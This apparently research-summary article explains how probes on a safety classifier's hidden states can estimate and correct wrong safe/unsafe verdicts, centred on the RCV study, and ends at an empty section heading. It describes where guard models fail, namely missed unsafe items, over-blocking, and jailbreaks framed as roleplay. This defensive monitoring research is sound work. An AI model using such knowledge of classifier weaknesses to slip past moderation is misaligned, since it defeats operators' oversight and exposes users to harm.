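# Estimating when an LLM safety classifier is wrong from its internal representations

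## What is a safety classifier, and when is its verdict wrong?

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels the text entering or leaving a large language model (LLM) as safe or unsafe. Companies that build chatbots and other products on LLMs run a classifier beside the main model and use its labels to decide what to block. Most of its mistakes go unnoticed because live conversations don't come with correct labels to compare against.

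One way to estimate when a classifier is wrong is to examine the long lists of numbers that its neural network computes on the way to a verdict. A second, much smaller model can learn from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers accompany wrong verdicts. The system in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (RCV; Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses this method to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong and to raise an alarm when the estimates shift over time. Both uses require a standard for what counts as a wrong verdict, and that standard differs between operators.

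The classifier can label the user's prompt before the LLM responds (input filtering) or label the response before the user sees it (output filtering). According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation page for a widely compared guard model, input filtering stops unsafe material earliest, while output filtering gives the LLM a chance to answer a dangerous prompt harmlessly, leaving nothing to block. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for prompts, mentions that labels can be used for routing, logging, escalation and further review as well as blocking. Sandoval and Topcu study the case where the application submits the prompt and response together. Each such pair is an item, and the classifier's binary output on it, SAFE or UNSAFE,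 is the verdict.

Recent guard models vary widely in size. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models with 20 and 120 billion, and Mistral has since released Shieldstral, with 3 billion.

### From scores to verdicts

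Most of these models are LLMs retrained for moderation. The pattern goes back to *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the categories violated. Both words are single tokens, the units in which an LLM processes text, so the first token determines the verdict.

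An LLM picks its next token by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a verdict only two of those logits matter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write out the conversion. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s).

With u = 2 and s = 3, the probability is 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the verdict SAFE. The operator chooses the threshold, and lowering it to 0.2 would change the verdict to UNSAFE without any change to the model. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the page for the previous model in that line, also recommends reading off the probability and then applying a threshold.

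Other guard models output a score instead of words. A small final layer, called a classification head, computes the score from the network's internal numbers, and the verdict depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Beaver, one of the classifiers in the RCV study, outputs a continuous score called a "harm cost". One variant of Qwen3Guard has a head that scores the response token by token as the LLM generates it, so an application can stop a bad answer before it is complete. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a compact model that labels safety, harm category, jailbreak strategy (the trick used to get around an LLM's safeguards) and refusal in a single pass.

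Either way, the verdict comes with a number that looks like a measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident, so the number is a weak guide to whether the verdict is wrong.

### Whose policy decides

Safety has no agreed formal definition. Sandoval and Topcu therefore call a verdict wrong when it conflicts with the written policy of the application's operator. The same verdict on an item can then be right for one operator and wrong for another. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity tool but could do harm on a mental health platform.

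Even a single company's policies change. Under the guidelines that Inan and colleagues wrote at Meta in 2023, a response to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation if it doesn't include links to health resources, however supportive it is. The corresponding category for Llama Guard 3 covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A supportive reply without such links is therefore unsafe under the older guidelines but, on a plain reading, safe under the newer ones.

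The Qwen Team measured how much such differences matter. Its models have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Operators can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of UNSAFE verdicts that are right.) On another dataset, Aegis, strict mode did better, scoring 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The two modes use the same weights and differ only in how they treat borderline content, so no single setting suits both sets of annotators.

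A guard model's published error rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Meta's page for Llama Guard 3 reports that it caught 93% of unsafe English responses in an internal test. The later page for Llama Guard 4 reports 69% for the new model on a different internal test, four points higher than Llama Guard 3, which implies about 65% for the older model. The tests differ in their content and how they average results, as well as in what they count as unsafe, so policy cannot explain the whole gap. An operator whose policy and traffic differ from those in both tests can infer little from either figure.

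A conventional classifier never receives the policy it is meant to apply. OpenAI explains that it learns from thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the rule behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as text along with the content and reason about how it applies. This removes one source of mismatch between policy and verdict, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that its reasoning models are too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform carries. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger model reviews. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

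Cost also limits how many items can be given correct labels. A policy written in ordinary language can't be checked mechanically, so human annotators or an LLM judge must apply it to each item. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives the policy as its instructions and returns a label. The label that the annotators or judge assign is the item's reference label, written Y*. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. An operator can pay for a collection of that size once, in advance. Labelling every live item would require enough annotators to keep up with the traffic, or a call to the judge for each item, and an operator willing to pay for those calls could use the judge instead of the classifier. Old labels also become less useful as the traffic changes.

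### Two errors and how to count them

A wrong SAFE verdict is always a missed unsafe item, meaning the classifier let an unsafe item through. A wrong UNSAFE verdict is always over-blocking, meaning the classifier blocked an item whose reference label is safe.

Over-blocking often happens because a harmless prompt contains words that are common in attacks. The Qwen Team tried to keep Qwen3Guard from learning that certain phrasings are dangerous in themselves by pairing training prompts, such as a question about making a bomb, with near-identical harmless ones, such as a question about making a cake. The problem persists in newer systems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and a third model raised more false alarms as more of these words were added to harmless prompts. Misses tend to happen when a prompt disguises its harmful intent. The GLiGuard paper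 lists both sensitivity to benign trigger words and harmful intent framed as roleplay as weaknesses to address in future work.

An invented example of 1,000 items shows how the usual measures treat the two errors. The classifier gives 800 SAFE verdicts, of which 48 are wrong, and 200 UNSAFE verdicts, of which 30 are wrong.

| | Reference label safe | Reference label unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
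| Verdict SAFE | 752 | 48 (missed unsafe items) | 800 |
| Verdict UNSAFE | 30 (over-blocked) | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 782 | 218 | 1,000 |

Adherence, the share of verdicts that agree with the reference label, is (752 + 170) / 1,000 = 0.922. Recall, the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier blocks, is 170 / 218 = 0.780. The over-block rate (also called the false positive rate), the share of truly safe items that the classifier blocks, is 30 / 782 = 0.038. Precision, the share of UNSAFE verdicts that are right, is 170 / 200 = 0.85. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.813.

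An adherence of 0.922 overstates how well the classifier works. It misses more than a fifth of the unsafe material, and a classifier that blocked nothing would still score 0.782 because most of the traffic is safe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* argues that recall should come first, since a miss does more harm than a false alarm. But recall alone is also misleading, because a classifier that blocks everything has a recall of 1. An operator needs both error rates, since lowering the threshold for UNSAFE generally raises recall but also increases over-blocking.

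Each row of the table is a verdict group, which contains all items with the same verdict. Sandoval and Topcu call this a regime. Of the SAFE verdicts, 6% are wrong, compared with 15% of the UNSAFE verdicts. A system that later corrects verdicts can catch some of the 48 harmful items that the classifier missed. If it changes 24 of them to UNSAFE, its caught share is 0.5.

### Hidden states, probes and calibration

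The table requires reference labels. RCV estimates errors without them by using the classifier's hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally before its output. An LLM processes text in a stack of layers and computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token at every layer. Sandoval and Topcu use one of these vectors, written Z. For Llama Guard 3, Z is the 4,096-entry vector in the last layer at the position where the model produces "safe" or "unsafe".

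A probe is a small model that takes a larger model's hidden states as input and leaves the larger model unchanged. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each entry of Z by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total t, and converts t into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−t). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 1.4 gives about 0.80.

The training labels determine what the probability refers to. Many probes predict whether content is harmful. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained such probes on the hidden states of the LLM that serves the user, so that no separate guard model has to run. Their most elaborate version, with 35 million added parameters, reached an F1 of 88.6 on the WildGuardMix dataset, against 88.9 for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. A correctness probe, by contrast,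 uses the guard model's hidden state to estimate the probability that the guard model's verdict agrees with Y*. If a response contains working instructions for a weapon, a good harm probe gives it a high score regardless of any classifier's verdict, while a good correctness probe gives a low score if the verdict was SAFE and a high one if it was UNSAFE.

Once the verdict is known, each of the two quantities determines the other, because a SAFE verdict is correct exactly when the reference label is safe. A harm probe can replace a guard model, whereas a correctness probe needs a guard model to check. The correctness probe learns from that model's right and wrong verdicts under one operator's policy.

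For either kind, two properties of the probabilities matter. One is calibration, which means that the probabilities match how often the verdicts are correct. For example, 80% of the verdicts scored 0.8 should be correct. The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin holds 600 verdicts with an average score of 0.95, of which 90% are correct, and the other holds 400 with an average score of 0.70, of which 68% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

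The other property is ranking, which the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures. For a correctness probe, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct verdicts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct verdict scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

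A model can rank items well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes its probabilities too low. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard ranked items best on average by a measure related to AUROC, but its F1 was lower than that of the paper's own model on two prompt datasets. The paper attributes this to brittle thresholds. A system that reverses every verdict with an estimated probability of being correct below one half depends on calibration as well as ranking.

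### The classifiers, datasets and judge in the RCV study

Sandoval and Topcu tested three existing classifiers. Llama-Guard-3-8B's verdict is based on the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", with a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard-7B generates a longer assessment, and its verdict comes from the part on whether the response is harmful. The hidden state at that point has 4,096 entries. They used Beaver, which has a classification head and a hidden state of 5,120 entries, to check that the method works on a different design.

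The items come from two English datasets of single exchanges with human safety labels: 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11,708 from WildGuardMix. Each of ten runs used a new split of the items, with 45% for training the probes, 35% for calibrating them and 20% for evaluation. All responses to the same prompt stayed in the same portion. WildGuard was trained on most of the WildGuardMix items, so it probably makes fewer errors on them than it would on new exchanges.

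Under the operator's policy in the study, an item is unsafe if it contains harmful content or if the assistant agrees to help with a harmful request, even when nothing harmful follows. WildGuard's training covered the second criterion, but the training of Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver did not, so the study has a known, built-in mismatch between those two classifiers' policies and the operator's.

GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied Y* by applying the policy to every item. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items and 93% of the WildGuardMix items. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, was 0.838 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.766 on WildGuardMix. Kappa is lower on WildGuardMix, despite the higher raw agreement, because its labels are more lopsided. The figures imply chance agreement of about 0.70 there, compared with 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF.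 GPT-5-Nano runs with a fixed amount of randomness, so a second pass could label some borderline items differently. Sandoval and Topcu stored the labels from one pass and used them throughout.

The judge is thus a usable stand-in for human annotators, but it disagrees with the human labels on 7 to 8% of items. This error matters because the best uncorrected classifier in the study disagrees with the judge about as often, on about 7% of items. A gain of a few points in adherence means closer agreement with GPT-5-Nano's application of the policy, and a separate check against the human labels is needed to tell whether people would see the same improvement.

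RCV also assumes that the operator can read the classifier's hidden states for every verdict. Operators can do this if they run an open model on their own machines, but customers who can reach a classifier only through a provider's interface get at most a confidence score with each verdict.

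## How can a probe on hidden states estimate that a verdict is wrong?

To train a correctness probe, the operator runs the classifier on labelled items, saves the hidden state for each verdict, marks the verdict right or wrong, and fits the probe to predict that mark from the hidden state. The probe can then estimate whether the classifier's verdicts on new items are right, without needing labels for them.

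The idea predates LLM guard models, and Sandoval and Topcu name two forerunners. ConfidNet (Corbière and colleagues, 2019) attaches a small network to a classifier with fixed weights and trains it to predict the probability that the classifier is correct. The system abstains when that probability is low. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) train a language model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows an answer, where IK stands for "I know". Neither method changes the original output.

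*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) fitted a probe to features that describe how an LLM's internal vector changes from layer to layer. The paper tested nine LLMs on five multiple-choice tasks. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability the LLM assigned to its chosen answer in 41 of the 45 LLM-task combinations. The gains were largest where that probability was least reliable.

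### Evidence from LLM judges

LLM judges are the models most similar to guard models, since they also read a text and return a verdict that may be wrong. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare two answers to a question, reason about them in writing and then pick the better one. Their probe is a single linear layer applied to the last token's hidden state in a middle layer of the judge. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts, half from tasks with checkable answers and half from comparisons where people had stated a preference.

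Training minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). The expected score is lowest when the estimate equals the true frequency of correct verdicts, so training pushes the probe towards calibrated probabilities. For example, if verdicts are right 70% of the time, an estimate of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while an estimate of 0.9 gives 0.25.

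Radharapu and colleagues compared the probe with two common alternatives: having the judge state its confidence as a number, and running the judge ten times and using the share of runs that agree with the majority as the confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) for a judge based on Llama 70B.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
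|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, same source as training | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Human preferences, same source as training | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe needs one run of the judge instead of ten, which saves about 90% of the computation. But even on familiar data, the majority method had a slightly lower ECE than the probe with a Qwen judge on human preferences (0.065 against 0.077).

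On RewardBench, the probe was less well calibrated than stated confidence for all six of the standard judges tested. For one of them, its ECE was 0.190, against 0.007 for stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues say this is because RewardBench is easy, with the judges right about 86% of the time, compared with roughly 58 to 79% on the tasks used for training. The probe's scores stay cautious and so are too low, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, happens to match their accuracy. They suggest that cautious scores could suit safety-critical uses, which holds if a low score only sends a verdict for review. If a system instead reverses verdicts scored below one half, scores that are too low would turn correct verdicts into errors.

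Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probe can tell wrong verdicts from correct ones. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC, which measures how well its scores rank correct verdicts above wrong ones, ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. It was 0.58 for the Llama 70B judge in the table. As Eusebi and colleagues point out, a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but is useless for ranking. The Llama judge is right on about 64% of JudgeBench pairs, so giving every verdict a score of 0.64 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify errors.

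An LLM judge sometimes changes its choice when the two answers it is comparing swap places. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict this from the hidden state just before the verdict in the original order. The training labels came from running the judge again with the answers swapped, so no annotators were needed. On 534 JudgeBench pairs and four small judges, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a baseline that combined stated confidence, the gap between the verdict logits, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. Without further training, the probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 on another dataset, MT-Bench.

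Sensitivity to order is only a rough sign of error. The judges agreed with the reference answer 60 to 69% of the time when their choice stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and 47 to 51% of the time when it changed. A guard model that labels one item at a time has no answers to swap, so this study supports the general method more than its application to safety.

The largest study of judges, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), trained its probes on human labels. It examined 50 judges on a benchmark designed so that the better answer looks worse. The verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders, while a probe on the hidden states agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that difference comes from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part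 of the hidden states that length, position, formatting and similar surface features could predict, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled training labels.

Gains were much smaller on benchmarks without such traps. On pku-safe, a safety preference dataset, agreement was 60.8% for the order-averaged verdict and 64.7% for the probe. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, the hidden states gave no advantage. The benefit thus depends on whether the judge's final step loses information from earlier steps. An operator can't assume this loss occurs for a given classifier and policy.

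### Why useful information can survive fine-tuning

A probe can correct a classifier only if the hidden state contains evidence that is not reflected in the verdict. Sandoval and Topcu use the way guard models are trained to explain why a hidden state would contain such evidence. Pretraining on general text gives an LLM features for many properties of a conversation. Fine-tuning for moderation then changes how the model turns these features into a verdict more than it changes the features. A classifier trained only to detect harmful content may therefore still represent whether the assistant agreed to help with a crime. An operator whose policy forbids such agreement can train a probe that gives this feature more weight. The probe only recombines information that the classifier has already computed.

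Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested three open guard models on records of LLM agents, which act by calling software tools. To isolate unsafe tool use, they paired safe and unsafe records with byte-identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called, which left out some information in the unsafe record. The models' output scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance.

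The hidden states did much better. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the average hidden state of the safe records from that of the unsafe ones and used the resulting direction to score held-out pairs. The best layers of the guard models ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, compared with up to 98% in general-purpose LLMs. Accuracy fell to near chance when they made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, so the direction responds to the mismatch between the action and its tool, not merely to missing text.

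Other evidence suggests that models have harm-related features before any safety training. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, an undated collection of probes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for probes that separate safe from unsafe English text in five models without safety fine-tuning. These probes, trained on English, transferred poorly to similar Russian text, where macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) fell from about 0.80 to between 0.40 and 0.46 for four of the five models.

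These findings don't show that the classifier used the information to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can decode, information that affects the output, and information that the judge relied on. A correctness probe only needs information it can decode, and the most useful features for correcting a classifier are those it didn't use in its verdict.

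The choice of layer could matter a lot. In Jiao and Anderson's experiments, the signal for unsafe tool use peaked in the intermediate layers and weakened towards the last. Radharapu and colleagues also found that middle layers gave the best calibrated estimates. Sandoval and Topcu tested different types of probe and kinds of input, but not different layers. RCV takes its input from the final layer, so it may miss information that the classifier computed in earlier ones.

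### The RCV recipe

Sandoval and Topcu first run the classifier on every labelled item and save the verdict with its hidden state Z. For Llama-Guard-3, a single pass gives both. For WildGuard, they let the model finish its written assessment, then feed the same text through it again to record the state. Beaver also takes two passes. An operator who copied this procedure exactly would need an extra pass on each live item with WildGuard or Beaver.

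Each verdict is then marked 1 if it agrees with the reference label Y* and 0 if it doesn't. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the 45/35/20 split gives roughly 7,400 items for training, 5,700 for calibration and 3,300 for evaluation. Without splitting by prompt, the probe could train on one response and be evaluated on a near-copy of that item, which would inflate its results.

Next, Sandoval and Topcu split the training items by verdict, SAFE or UNSAFE, and fit a separate logistic regression to each group. With Llama-Guard-3, each regression has 4,096 weights and a constant. That many weights could fit chance patterns in a few thousand examples, so training penalizes large weights. They choose the penalty's strength separately for each group, based on AUROC on the calibration items.

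The regression's total t for an item might still give a probability that is too extreme or too timid. Platt calibration, also called logistic calibration, adjusts it with two more numbers, a and b, fitted to the calibration items:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·t + b)).

Suppose t = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 before calibration. If the fitted values are a = 0.7 and b = −0.2, the adjusted total is 1.2 and the probability falls to 0.77. As long as the slope a is positive, calibration changes the probabilities of items within a verdict group but not their order.

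For each new item, the classifier produces a verdict and Z. The verdict determines which of the two probes is used, and that probe outputs the probability that the verdict is correct. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of error. Across the three classifiers and two datasets, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.961 and ECEs of 0.011 to 0.014 on the evaluation items.

These AUROCs are far above those for the judges on JudgeBench, but the tasks are not comparable. JudgeBench has hard questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and its items come from a different source than the probe's training data, whereas the RCV probes were tested on new prompts from their training datasets. The AUROC also covers both verdict groups, so a probe can raise it just by giving lower scores to the group with more errors. In the invented example from the previous section, 6% of SAFE verdicts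 and 15% of UNSAFE verdicts were wrong. A score that depended only on the verdict, 0.94 for SAFE and 0.85 for UNSAFE, would have an AUROC of 0.60.

Training a correctness probe takes thousands of labelled items, and only the scoring of live items needs no labels. The training and calibration portions together contain about 13,100 labelled items on PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 on WildGuardMix. If the classifier is usually right, few of the labelled items will be examples of wrong verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu would reconsider their calibration method if a group had fewer than about 100 calibration items, or fewer than 15 in either class (right or wrong verdicts). If 6% of SAFE verdicts are wrong, an operator needs about 250 SAFE verdicts in the calibration portion to expect 15 errors.

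### Why each verdict group has its own probe

Signs of harm in Z make a SAFE verdict less likely to be correct and an UNSAFE verdict more likely to be correct, because wrong SAFE verdicts are misses and wrong UNSAFE verdicts are over-blocking. A single logistic regression has only one weight for each entry of Z, so it can't use the same signs of harm to lower the estimated chance of being correct for SAFE verdicts and raise it for UNSAFE verdicts.

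Z also contains information about the verdict, but a linear probe cannot make full use of it. A verdict is right when it and the policy label are both safe or both unsafe. On a chart with the evidence for the verdict on one axis and the evidence for the policy label on the other, the right verdicts lie in two opposite corners and the wrong ones in the other two, so no straight line separates them.

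**One calibration for both groups.** Sandoval and Topcu first describe the problem at the level of calibration. Take all the items to which a shared probe gives the same score u. Let w be the fraction of them with the verdict SAFE, and let q_s and q_u be the probabilities that the SAFE and UNSAFE verdicts at this score are correct. The best possible shared calibration assigns the score its overall probability of being correct, m(u). Splitting the correct verdicts by group gives

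m(u) = w·q_s + (1 − w)·q_u.

Subtracting q_u from both sides shows how far the shared value is from the truth for UNSAFE verdicts:

m(u) − q_u = w·(q_s − q_u).

Suppose 1,000 items have the score u and 900 of them have the verdict SAFE, so w = 0.9. If q_s = 0.95 and q_u = 0.60, then 855 of the 900 SAFE verdicts and 60 of the 100 UNSAFE verdicts are correct. The shared value is 915 / 1,000 = 0.915, which is 0.035 too low for SAFE verdicts and 0.315 too high for UNSAFE ones. The smaller group has the larger error because it contributes less to the average.

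This kind of error can prevent corrections. If only 40% of the UNSAFE verdicts at that score were correct, the shared value would still be 0.895. A rule that reverses verdicts with values below 0.5 would leave all 100 UNSAFE verdicts in place, including 60 that blocked harmless items. If the UNSAFE group were calibrated separately, its value would be 0.40 and the rule would reverse those verdicts.

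An ECE computed over all verdicts together hides the problem, because one group's underestimate cancels the other's overestimate, making the shared value exactly right for the mixture of the two. In Sandoval and Topcu's results, designs with one probe and one calibration have ECEs of 0.012 to 0.018, hardly worse than RCV's. To check whether the probabilities are well calibrated for blocked items, an operator has to compute the ECE for UNSAFE verdicts separately.

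If both groups share one set of probe weights, calibrating them separately can assign different probabilities to the same score, but it can't change how the probe combines the entries of Z to get that score. With shared weights v, the calibrated totals for the two groups are a_s·(v·Z) + b_s and a_u·(v·Z) + b_u, where v·Z is the weighted sum of the entries. The effective weights, a_s·v and a_u·v, are always multiples of each other.

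In an invented example, the hidden state has two entries, one for explicit harmful content and one for the assistant's agreement to help. SAFE verdicts from a classifier trained on content rarely involve explicit material, so agreement is the main clue that a SAFE verdict is wrong. The ideal weights for predicting that the verdict is correct might then be (−1, −3). For UNSAFE verdicts, explicit content could be the better evidence that the verdict is correct, with ideal weights of (2, 1). No shared v can match both, because its entries would need to be in the ratio 1 to 3 for SAFE verdicts and 2 to 1 for UNSAFE verdicts.

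Sandoval and Topcu prove the general version in the same way. The logistic function gives different outputs for different totals, so a shared probe can match both ideal probes everywhere only if its weights are multiples of both ideal sets of weights. This is impossible if those sets point along different lines. Two probes can therefore represent some combinations that one can't, but experiments are needed to show whether real classifiers produce such combinations.

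One direction would still be enough if the two groups' ideal weights were exact opposites, such as (−1, −3) and (1, 3). The SAFE group's calibration would then have a negative slope.

A single regression could let the weights vary with the verdict as flexibly as two separate regressions do, if its inputs were Z, the verdict, and the product of the two. Eusebi and colleagues similarly multiply each feature in their probe by the LLM's confidence, so that the feature's weight can change with confidence.

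### What the ablation found

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Sandoval and Topcu tested all four combinations of shared or separate probes with shared or separate calibrations, on the same data splits. The table shows the adherence of the corrected verdicts, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and classifier | One probe, one calibration | One probe, two calibrations | Two probes, one calibration | Two probes, two calibrations |
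|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

The fully separate design had higher adherence than the fully shared one in all 60 paired comparisons (three classifiers, two datasets and ten runs). When both designs used a single calibration, using two probes instead of one raised average adherence by 0.84 to 5.26 percentage points. The runs reuse the same items in different splits, so the 60 comparisons aren't independent, but they do show that the result doesn't depend on one particular split.

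Almost all of the gain comes from the separate probes. With these in place, a separate calibration changes average adherence by less than 0.03 points in each of the six cases. It improved 22 of the 60 runs, made 23 worse and left 15 unchanged. This makes sense because each regression already learns its own scale and constant from its own group, so calibration has little left to correct. The identity for m(u) is correct, but it describes a minor part of the problem in these data.

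Separate calibration helps somewhat when the probe is shared. For Beaver, it closes about two fifths of the gap between a shared probe and two probes on both datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raises adherence from 0.867 to 0.889, compared with 0.920 for two probes. For the other classifiers, it closes little or none of the gap.

Separate probes also outperform a shared probe when the probes are nonlinear. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Sandoval and Topcu repeated the comparison with a small neural network and with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. Separate probes raised the average AUROC for each type of probe and each classifier, by 0.2 to 4.6 points. A shared set of trees did not close the gap with several thousand training items and 5,120 inputs, although in principle it could have, because trees can represent evidence whose meaning depends on the verdict. For Beaver, the shared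 trees had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.961 for two linear probes.

### The paired probes are a policy classifier

The ablation compares RCV with a shared correctness probe, which is a weak competitor because it has to predict correctness rather than harm. Within one verdict group the two determine each other, so the output of each RCV probe converts directly into a probability of harm under the operator's policy:

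- for a SAFE verdict, p(unsafe) = 1 − p(correct);
- for an UNSAFE verdict, p(unsafe) = p(correct).

Suppose RCV estimates a probability of 0.2 that a SAFE verdict is correct. Then p(unsafe), the estimated probability that the item is unsafe, is 0.8, and RCV changes the verdict to UNSAFE. If the classifier had output UNSAFE and the second probe had returned 0.8, p(unsafe) would also be 0.8 and RCV would keep the verdict. With the threshold at one half, the final verdict is UNSAFE whenever p(unsafe) is above one half. The classifier's verdict only determines which of the two formulas RCV uses to compute p(unsafe).

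RCV with this threshold is thus a new classifier for the operator's policy, built on the old classifier's hidden states. For Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, the verdict adds no information to the vector Z, because the model computes the verdict from Z. But splitting by verdict lets a linear method fit a bent boundary instead of only a straight one.

The four-way probes in *LLM Guardrails Probing* lead to the same conclusion. They classify a guard model's verdicts as true positives, false positives, true negatives or false negatives. Once the verdict is known, only two of these classes are possible, and choosing between them means predicting the reference label.

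The obvious baseline is a single logistic regression trained on all items to predict Y* from Z, which Sandoval and Topcu's paper doesn't report. Their shared probe has to predict correctness, so it faces the conflict over signs of harm described above. A probe for Y* avoids that conflict because signs of harm always count towards the label "unsafe". Its output is the probability that an UNSAFE verdict is correct, and one minus its output is the probability that a SAFE verdict is correct. If the policy boundary is close to a straight line in Z, the ideal weights for the two verdict groups are opposites, and this single probe would serve for both groups. The 60 wins out of 60 don't show whether this is the case.

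Direct probes are a serious baseline because they have performed well elsewhere. Anthropic found that linear probes on the hidden states of the LLM being protected detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of that LLM's size, with almost no extra compute. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose LLM, to predict the safety labels of six agent benchmarks. It reached an average macro-F1 of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard model. Their probing method also performed about as well as full safety fine-tuning of the same LLM on the same data.

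Much of that lead depended on having labeled training examples similar to the test items. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn, the linear probe's average fell to 62.6, compared with 61.1 for the guard. RCV probably depends on similar examples too, since its main results come from training and evaluating on items from the same datasets.

Without a direct comparison, either a single probe for Y* or the separate RCV probes could turn out to be better. A single probe learns from every labelled item, while each RCV probe learns from only one verdict group, and the smaller group may contain few errors. But the classifier's mistakes may follow different patterns in the two groups. Missed unsafe items could depend mainly on features that the classifier's training covered poorly, and over-blocked items on harmless words that resemble an attack. Two sets of weights would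 then fit better than one, if there were enough examples to learn both.

If a single direct probe performed equally well, the improvement over the uncorrected classifier would still stand, but it would come from training a new policy classifier on good features, and splitting by verdict would be unnecessary. The guard model might also be unnecessary, since Jiao and Anderson obtained their results from a general-purpose LLM. Sandoval and Topcu could test a direct probe with little extra effort, because they already have the hidden states and labels and fit their probes on an ordinary processor.

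## Do hidden states reveal more than the confidence score or the text?

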